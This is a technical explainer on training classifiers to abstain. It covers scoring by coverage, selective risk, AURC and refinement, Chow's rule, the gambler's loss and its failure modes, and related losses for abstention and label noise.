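# Training classifiers to abstain: the gambler's loss and penalties on confident errors

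## What it means for a classifier to abstain, and how abstaining is scored

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might identify the species of bird in a photograph or decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. Ordinary classifiers answer every input, even when the answer is little better than a guess. In selective classification, the model may abstain, or decline to answer, on some inputs, which then typically go to a person or to a slower, more expensive system. In *The Art of Abstention*, Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021) say that handing over doubtful cases is acceptable and even desirable for medical and legal documents.

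The idea of letting a classifier abstain dates from the 1950s. A neural network needs no special training for this, because it already produces a number that can serve as its confidence, and a user can withhold the answers where that number is low. Two families of methods try to do better by changing the training. The gambler's loss gives the network an extra output to which it can assign probability instead of assigning it to a class. Confident-error regularisers penalise a network for giving its wrong answers higher confidence than its right ones. Both kinds of training can change how often the network is right and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The most common score combines these two effects, so judging the methods takes some care.

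### Where a network's confidence comes from

For each input, a network with m classes computes m real numbers called logits, z₁ to zₘ. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the highest value. People call these values probabilities, but softmax doesn't guarantee that they match how often each class is correct.

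Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss on examples with known labels. The standard loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class, averaged over the examples. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Fine-tuning takes a network already trained on a large general body of text or images and trains it further on a smaller labelled set for one task.

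In principle, training with cross-entropy ought to produce trustworthy probabilities, because expected cross-entropy is lowest exactly when the outputs match the true class frequencies. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues on that ground that fine-tuning promotes well-calibrated confidence when the training data represent the task. But a training set is finite, and a modern network can fit nearly all of it. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explained that once a network gets almost every training example right, it can still lower the loss by moving the probabilities on those answers closer to 1. Its confidence on new inputs rises too, including on some it gets wrong. When they trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network overfit to cross-entropy, which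 made its probabilities less reliable.

Fine-tuned networks show the same weakness. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting bins by size. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two image networks and found calibration errors of 9.2 percentage points on bird species and 4.3 on car models. Trojan and Gebala (2026), in *HypeLoRA*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. It was right 92.6% of the time with a calibration error of 7.2 points, and across their tasks the predictions bunched near the extreme probabilities. Small training sets seem to make calibration worse, as Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian-LoRA*.

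Classifiers tend to be overconfident, but not always. According to *No Free Efficiency* (2026), a growing gap between the top logit and the others worsens calibration when confidence rises without a matching gain in correctness. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) found both overconfidence and underconfidence while fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but the overconfidence was more severe. Chat models show a similar pattern, though they are trained differently. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that, across six open-weight language models, instruction tuning raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test by an average of 3.7 points and calibration error by 13.1.

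### A predictor, a score and a threshold

A selective classifier has a predictor that supplies the answer, a numerical confidence score for each answer, and a threshold. The model answers if the score reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses this definition, which leaves the choice of score open. The same predictor can be paired with different scores, some useful and some worthless.

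Two quantities describe the result at a given threshold:

coverage = inputs answered / all inputs

selective risk = wrong answers given / inputs answered

A model that answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 40 of those wrong has a coverage of 0.8 and a selective risk of 5%. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and with a good score it also lowers selective risk. Varying the threshold across its range traces a curve of selective risk against coverage. The area under this curve (AURC) summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, interpret the AURC as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is chosen uniformly at random.

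No score can bring the area to zero for a model that makes mistakes. If a model is right on 90% of inputs, an ideal score would rank all its errors last, so selective risk would stay at zero up to a coverage of 0.9 and then rise to 10% at full coverage. For a model that is right on 60% of inputs, the smallest possible area is much larger, because even with an ideal score the errors start at a coverage of 0.6. Rabanser and Papernot note, from earlier work, that area measures of this kind favour models that are already accurate when they answer everything. This bias matters a great deal when a training method changes accuracy.

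### Chow's rule

Where should the threshold sit? There is an exact answer for an idealised case, which bears the name of C. K. Chow. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and abstaining costs a fixed amount c. Suppose also that the true class probabilities are known. If the most probable class has probability p, then answering with it costs 1 − p on average, while abstaining costs c. Answering is therefore the better policy when

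p > 1 − c

With c = 0.2, the model should answer when the top probability exceeds 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this case to show that, with two classes, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8.

Franc and colleagues extend the rule to mistakes of unequal severity, where the model should answer if the expected loss of its best answer is below the penalty for abstaining. They also consider users who cannot set that penalty. One such user might want the highest coverage with a selective risk of at most 2%, and another the lowest selective risk with a coverage of at least 80%. The optimal policies for these two users differ only in their cut-off for expected loss. Under each policy, the model answers inputs below the cut-off and, if necessary, chooses at random which inputs exactly at the cut-off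 to answer.

Chow's rule assumes that the class probabilities are known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when those probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) likewise warns against using the rule with inexact scores estimated from data, which include the scores of every trained network. For example, suppose an overconfident network's answers at a stated confidence of 0.8 are right only 65% of the time. A threshold of 0.8 accepts these answers at an expected loss of 0.35 each, although the loss from abstaining would have been 0.2.

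A user who distrusts the stated probabilities can still choose the threshold on held-out labelled data, adjusting it until coverage or selective risk reaches the desired level. Only the order of the scores then matters, not their size. Franc and colleagues prove that any score that puts inputs in the same order as their expected loss is enough to build the optimal policy.

### Accuracy, calibration and ranking quality

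Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right, so that about 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 turn out correct. Ranking quality is how well the confidence score places right answers above wrong ones. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If a model is right on 90% of inputs and reports a confidence of 0.9 on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't be used to choose which answers to withhold. If the same model instead reports 0.99 on every right answer and 0.98 on every wrong one, its confidence on the wrong answers is very badly calibrated, but withholding every answer that scores below 0.985 removes all the errors.

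Temperature scaling, a correction applied after training, shows the difference. It divides all the logits by a single positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax, using the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out data. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predictions and the accuracy do not change. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the calibration error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points.

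With two classes the order of inputs does not change either. Write Δ for the lead of the winning logit over the losing one. The confidence is then

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T))

which rises with Δ whatever the temperature. Take two inputs with leads of 4 and 2. At T = 1 their confidences are 0.98 and 0.88, and at T = 2 they are 0.88 and 0.73. Both have come down, and the first still stands above the second. A user who wants to answer half the inputs will answer the same half before and after. Only a user who keeps a fixed threshold, say the 0.8 from Chow's rule, sees a change: the second input was above the line and now falls below it. So calibration matters for a threshold that comes from costs and drops out for a threshold that comes from a target coverage.

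Temperature scaling can change how examples rank by confidence when there are more than two classes, because confidence then depends on the winning logit's lead over each rival. Xin and colleagues write that it leaves the ranking of all examples unchanged, but this is exact only for two classes. For example, with three classes, the winning logit might lead both rivals by 1 on one input, and lead one rival by 0.2 and the other by 10 on a second. The confidences are then 0.58 and 0.55 at T = 1, but 0.41 and 0.51 at T = 3, so the order reverses. Rabanser and Papernot work out when such reversals occur and judge their effect on selective performance to be small. In their tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration for all three networks and left the distance to the ideal risk–coverage curve largely unchanged.

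Terms in this area are used loosely enough that a reader has to check the formulas. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examines how fine-tuning affects the "calibration" of confidence scores for generated text, but it measures how well the scores rank outputs, based on how much the average quality of the remaining outputs improves as the least confident ones are discarded. Fine-tuning made the ranking worse in 112 of 216 combinations of model, task and score, and better in the other 104, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can move the ranking in either direction even without a special loss.

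### Counting misranked pairs

Ranking quality needs a score of its own. The natural unit is a pair made of one right and one wrong answer. A pair is misranked if the wrong answer has the higher confidence. Let R be the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones, n their total, and M the number of misranked pairs. Xin and colleagues introduced the reversed pair proportion:

RPP = M / n²

Zero is ideal. The denominator is unfortunate, however, because there are only R × W pairs that could go wrong, and that product depends on accuracy. At 60% accuracy the worst possible RPP is 0.24, and at 90% it is 0.09. Xin and colleagues treat RPP as a measure that the classifier's accuracy does not directly affect, and this is too generous to it. Gu and Hopkins (2023), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*, kept the count and changed the denominator,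 calling the result refinement:

refinement = 1 − M / (R × W)

Ignoring ties, refinement is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it requires at least one of each. It is 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0 when every right answer has lower confidence. A random confidence score gets 0.5 on average at any accuracy, because each pair of right and wrong answers is equally likely to be ranked in either order.

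Their example shows how much the denominator matters. Two predictors each classify ten inputs, and the weaker one gets six right. From least to most confident, its answers are right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, wrong, right, right, right, right. The lowest right answer ranks below four wrong ones and the next ranks below three, which makes 7 misranked pairs. The stronger predictor gets nine right, but its single error has the third-highest confidence and so ranks above seven right answers, which also makes 7 misranked pairs. Both predictors have an RPP of 7/100.

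The weaker predictor has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs and a refinement of 1 − 7/24 = 17/24, or 0.71. The stronger has 9 × 1 = 9 pairs and a refinement of 1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or 0.22. The weaker predictor's ranking is clearly better than random, while the stronger's is clearly worse. Gu and Hopkins also use the example to argue against area measures. The area under the precision–recall curve, a relative of AURC for which higher is better, is 0.863 for the weaker predictor and 0.865 for the stronger, although random scores would average about 0.64 and 0.91, respectively.

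AURC goes further astray. The table takes it as the average of the selective risks at the ten possible levels of coverage.

| | Weaker predictor | Stronger predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Misranked pairs | 7 of 24 | 7 of 9 |
| RPP | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Refinement | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| AURC | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Expected AURC with a random score | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Selective risk at half coverage | 20% | 20% |

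The stronger predictor has the better AURC, even though its confidence score is harmful. At half coverage, both predictors make one error in five answers. Abstaining has cut the weaker predictor's error rate from 40% to 20% and raised the stronger predictor's from 10% to 20%. For the stronger predictor, withholding answers at random, or withholding none, would work better than using its confidence score.

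Refinement can also mislead, because it can fall when a model improves. Suppose further training corrects the weaker predictor's lowest-confidence wrong answer and changes nothing else. The model now gets seven right, its selective risk is no higher at any coverage, and its AURC falls from 0.22 to 0.20. But the newly right answer has lower confidence than the three remaining errors, so the count of misranked pairs rises to 9 out of 21 and refinement drops from 0.71 to 0.57. The ranking score gets worse because the corrected error was an easy one to flag. A fall in refinement after a change of training therefore doesn't prove that the model got worse, and a fall in AURC doesn't prove that its ranking improved. For this reason, Gu and Hopkins call for reporting refinement alongside an area measure for methods that alter the loss. Full-coverage accuracy should be reported as well.

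### Two baselines that need no special training

The simplest confidence score is the highest class probability that the model outputs, called softmax response or maximum softmax probability. It requires no extra computation and has proved hard to improve on. It is also available after training with an unusual loss, so researchers can test whether the new loss improves the ranking by this score.

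Monte Carlo dropout measures confidence by running the same input through the network many times with dropout active. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step and is normally used only during training. The ordinary network, with dropout off, still makes the prediction, and each extra run gives a probability for the predicted class. The confidence score is either the average of those probabilities or the negative of their variance, since an answer that changes a lot when units drop out is thought to deserve less trust. Gu and Hopkins used 30 runs per input, which takes roughly 30 times as much computation as a single run. Studies disagree on whether these scores improve on softmax response. Xin and colleagues found the variance score worse, while Gu and Hopkins found both scores better more often than not.

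Both baselines use the trained network without changing it. Rabanser and Papernot argue that substantial gains require scores that reorder the inputs using richer information about each one, and changing the training loss is one way to look for such scores. The gambler's loss adds an abstention output to the m class outputs, and a high probability on this (m+1)-th output is a reason to abstain. Confident-error regularisers keep the m outputs unchanged and add a term to the loss that grows when wrong answers have high confidence.

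## How the gambler's loss trains an abstention output

Under cross-entropy, a network can lower its loss only by putting more probability on the true class. Under the gambler's loss, it can also move probability to an abstention output, which earns a fixed partial credit whatever the true class is. *Deep Gamblers* (Ziyin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) takes the idea from the mathematics of betting on horses, and betting is the easiest way to understand what the loss rewards.

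### A horse race with money held back

The race has m horses, one for each class, and the winner is the true label. A gambler starts with one unit of money, bets b₁ on the first horse, b₂ on the second and so on, and holds back a reserve b. These amounts add up to 1. A bet on the winner returns o times the stake, where o is the payoff. The other bets return nothing, and the reserve keeps its value. If horse j wins, the gambler ends the race with

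wealth = o × bⱼ + b

The gambler carries this wealth into the next race. Each race multiplies the gambler's wealth by some factor, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so wealth grows fastest in the long run if the gambler maximises the average logarithm of wealth after a single race. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, compared this goal with maximising expected money. On an even-money bet with an 80% chance of winning, staking everything each time gives the highest expected amount, but a gambler who keeps doing so will eventually go broke with probability one. A gambler who follows Kelly's formula stakes 60% each time and will, with probability one, eventually overtake anyone who stakes a different fixed share, and stay ahead.

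To turn the race into a loss, Ziyin and colleagues let the network's outputs play the part of the bets. The network has m + 1 logits, and softmax turns them into m class outputs and one abstention output, p_abstain. On a training example with true label y, the wealth is o × p_y + p_abstain. Dividing by o changes the logarithm only by a constant, so maximising the logarithm of wealth is the same as minimising

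loss = −log(p_y + p_abstain/o)

The gambler's loss requires no change to the network other than the added abstention output. When p_abstain is zero, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. When the network puts all its probability on abstaining, the loss is log o on every example, where o is the payoff. Cross-entropy gives the same loss when the true class has a probability of 1/o. At a payoff of 2.2, for instance, full abstention gives a loss of 0.79, the same as a probability of 0.45 on the true class.

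### The range of useful payoffs

The payoff o has to lie between 1 and the number of classes, m. If o is below 1, even a winning bet returns less than the gambler staked, so the gambler should keep all the money in reserve. If o is above m, the gambler can spread the reserve evenly over all m horses and collect o/m per unit, which is more than 1, whichever horse wins, so the reserve should always be empty. At o = m, a reserve is worth the same as an even spread of bets. Ziyin and colleagues prove both limits and compare the range between them to a racetrack whose organiser takes a cut of the bets.

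Within the range, lower payoffs encourage abstention. Ziyin and colleagues searched for the best payoff, o, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, trying values from 2 to 9.8 in steps of 0.2. With lower payoffs, the network learned to reject better, but the results varied more. When o was close to 1, the training error stayed high and the error at full coverage rose. When o was large, the abstention outputs became so small that numerical error affected them, and performance at low coverage got worse.

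The best payoff also depends on which confidence score the user plans to use. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), which compares ways of detecting unfamiliar inputs, selected the payoff on validation data separately for each of 20 scores. On CIFAR-10 the selected values included 2.2, 3 and 10. A payoff of 10 equals the number of classes, so for some scores the loss worked best when it gave the model no advantage for abstaining.

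Once the network is trained, the user sets the coverage by using held-out data to choose a cut-off on the abstention output, and abstains on inputs that score above it. Changing the coverage requires only a new cut-off. SelectiveNet, a rival method from the same year, builds the target coverage into its loss, so it must be retrained for each target. Changing the payoff in the gambler's loss also requires retraining.

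### The gradient, and how training collapses

Training moves each logit in the direction that lowers the loss. Under cross-entropy, the push on a logit is its target minus its current output, where the target is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Differentiating the gambler's loss gives the same rule with a target that is split between the true class and abstaining. The true class gets the weight

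w = p_y / (p_y + p_abstain/o)

and abstaining gets 1 − w. The pushes are therefore

- w − p_y on the logit of the true class,
- (1 − w) − p_abstain on the abstention logit,
- −pₖ on the logit of every other class k.

The first push is never negative, so the loss always favours the true class to some degree. The second can have either sign. A little algebra shows that the abstention logit rises when

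p_y / (1 − p_abstain) < 1/o

and falls when the inequality points the other way. The left side is the true class's share of the probability that is not on abstaining. With a payoff of 2.2, an example pushes the network towards abstaining whenever that share is below 0.45.

At the start of training this condition holds everywhere. With ten classes, o at 2.2 and all eleven outputs equal to 1/11, or 0.091, the true class's share is 0.1, far below 0.45. The weight w is 2.2/3.2, or 0.69, so the true-class logit gets a push of 0.60, the abstention logit 0.22 and each of the nine other class logits −0.09. The true class gains most on any single example, but it differs from one example to the next, so the pushes on the class logits largely cancel until the network can tell the classes apart. The abstention logit goes up on every example. Averaged over the ten classes, it gets a push of 0.22 and each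 class logit gets −0.02.

The network can then get stuck. If the abstention output has reached 0.99 and each class output is 0.001, the push on the true-class logit is only 0.0012, compared with 0.9 under cross-entropy for a ten-class network with equal outputs. The loss is close to log o, and the network gets almost no signal to improve its class outputs. In *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels*, Ziyin, Chen and colleagues (2020) call reducing the loss through the abstention output "trivial learning", because the abstention term is the same for every label and so teaches the network nothing about the classes.

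In the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, every payoff below 6.3 caused this collapse, producing a network that only abstained. Networks with payoffs of 6.3 or more did at least as well as ordinary ones. The gradient explains why low payoffs risk collapse. At 6.3, the true class needs a share of only 0.16 to reverse the push on the abstention logit, and the initial push is about a fifth as strong as at 2.2. The gradient doesn't explain why the boundary fell at 6.3. Its position presumably depends on the network, the data and the learning rate.

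To fix this, Ziyin and colleagues warm up the model with cross-entropy before switching to the gambler's loss. On CIFAR-10, the warm-up lasted 100 epochs (passes through the training data) for payoffs below 6.3. It lasted 50 epochs on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, for payoffs below 6.0, and 50 epochs on a two-class set of cats and dogs for every payoff. After a warm-up, the true class should already have a share above 1/o on most training examples, so the gambler's loss pushes the abstention logit down on those and up only on the rest. *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data* (2023), by other researchers, also used a warm-up, with 10 epochs of pretraining for payoffs of 1.5 and 2.

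Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) make a related criticism of the fixed payoff in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*. They argue that the loss doesn't explicitly guide abstention towards harder examples during training. The condition on the true class's share provides some guidance, but only after the class outputs have begun to separate hard examples from easy ones. Self-adaptive training, a later method that also has an abstention output, makes the guidance explicit. After some initial epochs, it replaces each label with a running mixture of the label and the network's predictions. The further this mixture moves from the label, the more the loss rewards abstaining on that example.

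### The ideal outputs when the class probabilities are known

What would the network output if training went perfectly? Suppose the gambler knows each horse's chance of winning, q₁ to qₘ. Kelly solved this problem in 1956 for a track that takes a cut, and Long (2026), in *Single-Event Multinomial Full Kelly via Implicit State Positions*, gives a short way to see the answer. A reserve of b is worth b whichever horse wins. Stakes of b/o on every horse would return exactly the same. The reserve therefore acts as a hidden stake of b/o on each horse, and since the best total stake on a horse worth backing equals its chance of winning, the gambler only has to top up the difference:

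bet on horse i = max(0, qᵢ − b/o)

If k horses get a bet, adding up the bets and the reserve and setting the total to 1 gives

b = o × (total chance of the horses without a bet) / (o − k)

To choose which horses to back, the gambler starts with b = 1 and no bets, then considers the horses from most to least likely. The gambler bets on a horse if o × qᵢ is greater than the current b, recalculates b after each bet, and stops at the first horse that fails the test. As long as any reserve remains, the number of horses backed is smaller than the payoff.

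For payoffs up to 2, this means that at most one class gets a bet. (At exactly 2 there can be ties between strategies, and the rule above picks the one with fewer bets.) If the top class has probability q₁, the ideal abstention output is

b = o × (1 − q₁) / (o − 1)   when q₁ is above 1/o,

b = 1   otherwise.

The abstention output falls steadily as the top probability rises. A cut-off on the abstention output therefore selects the same inputs as a cut-off on the top probability, in line with Chow's rule. With o = 2, top probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 give abstention outputs of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, so answering when the abstention output is below 0.4 is the same as answering when the top probability is above 0.8.

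The exception is the group of ties at b = 1. With o = 1.5, every input whose top probability is below 0.67 gets an abstention output of 1. The score can't rank these inputs, so a user who wants high coverage has to answer some of them with no basis for choosing which. The ideal output also assigns zero to every class on these inputs, so it doesn't determine a prediction. An actual softmax never outputs exactly zero, and the network will still have some highest class, but the ideal doesn't constrain which class that is.

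### How the abstention output can misrank inputs

With a payoff above 2, the classifier can bet on two classes at once, and the abstention score can rank inputs in the wrong order. For example, with three classes and a payoff of 2.2, suppose one input has class probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and a second has 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. The best guess is wrong half the time on the first input and a fifth of the time on the second, so with a good score the classifier should abstain on the first before the second.

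For the first input, 2.2 × 0.50 = 1.1, which is above 1, so the top class gets a bet and the reserve becomes 2.2 × 0.50/1.2 = 0.92. For the second class, 2.2 × 0.49 = 1.08, which is above 0.92, so it also gets a bet and the reserve becomes 2.2 × 0.01/0.2 = 0.11. The third class gets no bet because 2.2 × 0.01 = 0.022, which is below 0.11. The final outputs are 0.45, 0.44 and 0 for the three classes and 0.11 for abstaining.

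For the second input, the top class gets a bet and the reserve becomes 2.2 × 0.20/1.2 = 0.37. For the next class, 2.2 × 0.10 = 0.22 is below 0.37, so the process stops. The outputs are 0.63 for the top class, 0 for the other two classes and 0.37 for abstaining.

The abstention output is more than three times as high on the input that the classifier is more likely to get right. A user who withholds the prediction with the higher abstention output will therefore withhold the more reliable one and keep the one that is close to a coin toss. The table shows the same calculation for other payoffs.

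| Payoff o | Ideal abstention output for (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | Ideal abstention output for (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| 2.8 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The reason is that a gambler can hedge, while a classifier has to name one class. With 99% of the probability on two horses and a payoff above 2, the gambler can back both and expect a small profit whichever of them wins, so there is little need for a reserve. The loss gives credit for probability on the true class even when another class has slightly more, so it penalizes the resulting error only lightly.

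How often this matters depends on the payoff o and on how the classes get confused. Once the top class has a bet, the second class also gets one if it has more than 1/(o − 1) of the probability not assigned to the top class. At a payoff of 2.2 this threshold is 83%, so the problem arises only for inputs where two classes have nearly all the probability. At 6.3, the lowest payoff that worked on CIFAR-10 without a warm-up, the threshold is only 19%.

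The ideal class outputs and abstention output together still give the right ordering, although the abstention output alone does not. For any class with a bet, the class output plus b/o equals that class's true probability. In the example, 0.45 + 0.11/2.2 = 0.50 and 0.63 + 0.37/2.2 = 0.80. A user could therefore rank inputs by the top class output plus p_abstain/o, which is the quantity inside the loss with the predicted class in place of the true one. In the ideal case, this recovers Chow's ordering at any payoff between 1 and m, except that inputs whose top probability is below 1/o are tied.

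Softmax response can fail here if a user discards the abstention output and rescales the class outputs to sum to 1. Whenever only one class has a bet, its rescaled output is 1, whether its true probability is 0.6 or 0.99. With perfect training at a payoff of 2 or less, softmax response computed this way would therefore give no information about which predictions to trust. Without the rescaling, the top class output is 1 minus the abstention output, so both rank predictions the same way.

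Trained networks may not behave as this calculation predicts, because it assumes that the network can match the true probabilities for each input. Training provides only one label per image, and a large network can fit nearly all of those labels. For a training example that the network has memorised, the loss is lowest when the network bets everything on the label and keeps no reserve. The abstention output on new inputs then depends on how the network generalises and when training stops, and the betting formula covers neither. The example shows that a cut-off on the abstention output is not guaranteed to agree with Chow's rule when o is above 2, but experiments are needed to determine whether real networks misrank inputs in this way.

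### Losses that do recover Chow's rule

Other losses with an abstention output do come with such a guarantee. Theorists call a loss consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, leads to the best possible decisions. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention*, start from the costs behind Chow's rule, where c is the cost of abstaining. They rewrite the cost of a decision as

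(1 if the decision differs from the true label) + (1 − c) × (1 if the decision is not to abstain) − (1 − c)

A right answer gives 0 + (1 − c) − (1 − c) = 0, a wrong one gives 1, and abstaining gives 1 + 0 − (1 − c) = c, as it should. The two yes-or-no terms have no useful gradient, so the next step is to replace each with a smooth loss. With cross-entropy in both places and the constant dropped, the result is

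loss = −log p_y − (1 − c) × log p_abstain

Mozannar and Sontag proposed this loss in 2020 and proved it consistent. The ideal output is qᵢ/(2 − c) for each class i and (1 − c)/(2 − c) for abstaining. If the network answers when its top class output is higher than its abstention output, it therefore answers exactly when the top probability is above 1 − c. With c = 0.3, the abstention output is 0.41 on both of the earlier inputs. The top class output is 0.29 on the first, so the network abstains, and 0.47 on the second, so it answers.

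The consistent loss uses the abstention output differently, as a fixed threshold that the top class has to exceed. Ideally this output is the same for every input, so a cut-off on it alone would be useless. The gambler's loss combines p_y and p_abstain inside one logarithm, so probability on one can substitute for probability on the other. The consistent loss keeps them in separate terms, so the network can't lower one term by raising the other.

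Consistency is a limited reason to choose a loss. Mao and colleagues point out that the earlier guarantee holds only in the limit and only for the family of all possible functions, whereas any actual network belongs to a restricted family. They prove bounds that apply to a given family and a given distance from the minimum. They also introduce a two-stage version that uses a different loss in each stage of training. It consistently outperformed the single-stage losses on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, while the ranking of the single-stage losses varied by dataset. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) collects these results.

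*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* reaches Chow's rule without an abstention output. It trains one yes-or-no score for each class, with a penalty of 1 − c for wrongly claiming a class and c for missing the true class. Claiming a class that has probability q gives the lower expected penalty when (1 − c)(1 − q) is less than c × q, which simplifies to q > 1 − c. If c is below one half, at most one class can pass this test, and the model abstains when none does. The scores only have to fall on the right side of the threshold, so the method doesn't depend on accurate probabilities. But it trains the network for one value of c, whereas a user of the gambler's loss can choose the coverage after training.

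### The claim that the benefit lies in the features

Ziyin and colleagues, who introduced the gambler's loss, observe that anyone can calculate the best rejection score from the class probabilities without training a network to produce it. They see the core of the method as the loss leading the network to learn a different and better internal representation of the inputs. Liu Ziyin, the paper's first author, makes the same argument in a set of slides, *Careful Deep Learning*, writing that since the solution follows from the equations "without seeing the image", there should be no "magic" in it, and "The reason seems dynamical".

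The gambler's loss changes how much the network learns from each example. Suppose a hard example has 0.02 on its true class, 0.90 on abstaining and the rest on other classes, with a payoff of 2.2. The gradient on the true-class logit has magnitude 0.03. If the network had no abstention output but kept its class outputs in the same proportions, the gradient under cross-entropy would be 0.80, about thirty times as large. For an easy example with 0.90 on its true class and 0.05 on abstaining, the gradient is 0.08, compared with 0.05 under cross-entropy. The network therefore learns less from examples it abstains on and slightly more from those it already classifies well. Ziyin and colleagues believe that this is why many of their networks were also more accurate than ordinary ones at full coverage. If they are right, the gambler's loss could improve a classifier even for a user who ignores the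 abstention output.

The direct evidence in the 2019 paper is thin. It consists of plots of the features of a four-layer network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The plots were made with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The ten digits formed more clearly separated groups after training with the gambler's loss than in the ordinary network, where 4 overlapped with 9, 3 with 5 and 2 with 7. Such plots can suggest a hypothesis, but results from one small network on an easy dataset don't establish that better features cause better abstention.

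They also found that softmax response, applied to the network trained with the gambler's loss, rejected almost exactly the same points as the abstention output, and took this as a sign that the features explain the improvement. That inference depends on how the softmax response is computed. The outputs sum to 1, so a high abstention output forces the top class output down. If the class outputs keep their original scale, some agreement between the two scores is therefore automatic. Agreement after rescaling the class outputs would be stronger evidence, because it would mean that they contain their own information about doubt, which they would not in the ideal case with a single bet. A proper test has to compare the two scores on the same trained networks at matched coverage.

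### Abstaining on bad labels

If abstention changes what a network learns from each example, it should help when some of the labels are wrong. Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, built their deep abstaining classifier for this purpose. It too has an extra output, but the loss charges for abstention directly. Write r for the true class's share of the probability that is not on abstaining. Then

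loss = (1 − p_abstain) × (−log r) + α × (−log(1 − p_abstain))

The first term is cross-entropy on the classes, which shrinks as the network abstains. The second term penalizes abstaining, and α sets the size of the penalty.

The gambler's loss raises the abstention logit when −log r is above log o, and the other loss raises it when (1 − p_abstain) × (−log r) is above α. While p_abstain is small, these conditions are nearly the same, with α in place of log o. As p_abstain grows, the threshold on the classification loss, −log r, stays at log o under the gambler's loss but rises under the other loss, reaching 2α when p_abstain is 0.5 and 10α when p_abstain is 0.9.

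Even so, a fixed α works badly. Thulasidasan and colleagues argue that the share of examples on which the network abstains tends to either 0 or 1 during training, and they observed this in experiments with fixed values. If α is very small, the network abstains on everything and stops learning. Otherwise it eventually memorises the labels, including the wrong ones, and stops abstaining. They therefore train without abstention for 20 epochs, start α far below the level at which abstention would stop rising, and raise it steadily. The network first abstains on all but the easiest examples, then gradually starts to classify the others. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) instead tunes α during training to keep accuracy within a target range with as little abstention as possible.

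Thulasidasan and colleagues smudged 10% of the training photographs and gave them random labels. By epochs 120 to 150 the network was abstaining on about 10% of the training set, and at its best point on the validation data the photographs it rejected were almost exactly the smudged ones. Cutting the learning rate at epoch 160 then caused the network to start memorising the training data. With softmax response as the score, the network at its best point had a curve of selective risk against coverage that closely followed an ordinary network's. The large improvement came from deleting the rejected photographs and training a fresh network on the rest, so abstention was more valuable here for cleaning the data than for deciding which answers to withhold.

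Ziyin and colleagues (2020) apply the gambler's loss to the same problem. They write in one sentence that higher payoffs encourage abstention, but this contradicts their own formulas. Their theory uses the ideal solution with a single bet. If the label of an example is right with a probability below 1/o, the best output is to abstain completely, and they call such an example "not learnable". When random label errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes, only the top class gets a bet at any payoff between 1 and m, so the misranking described above can't occur.

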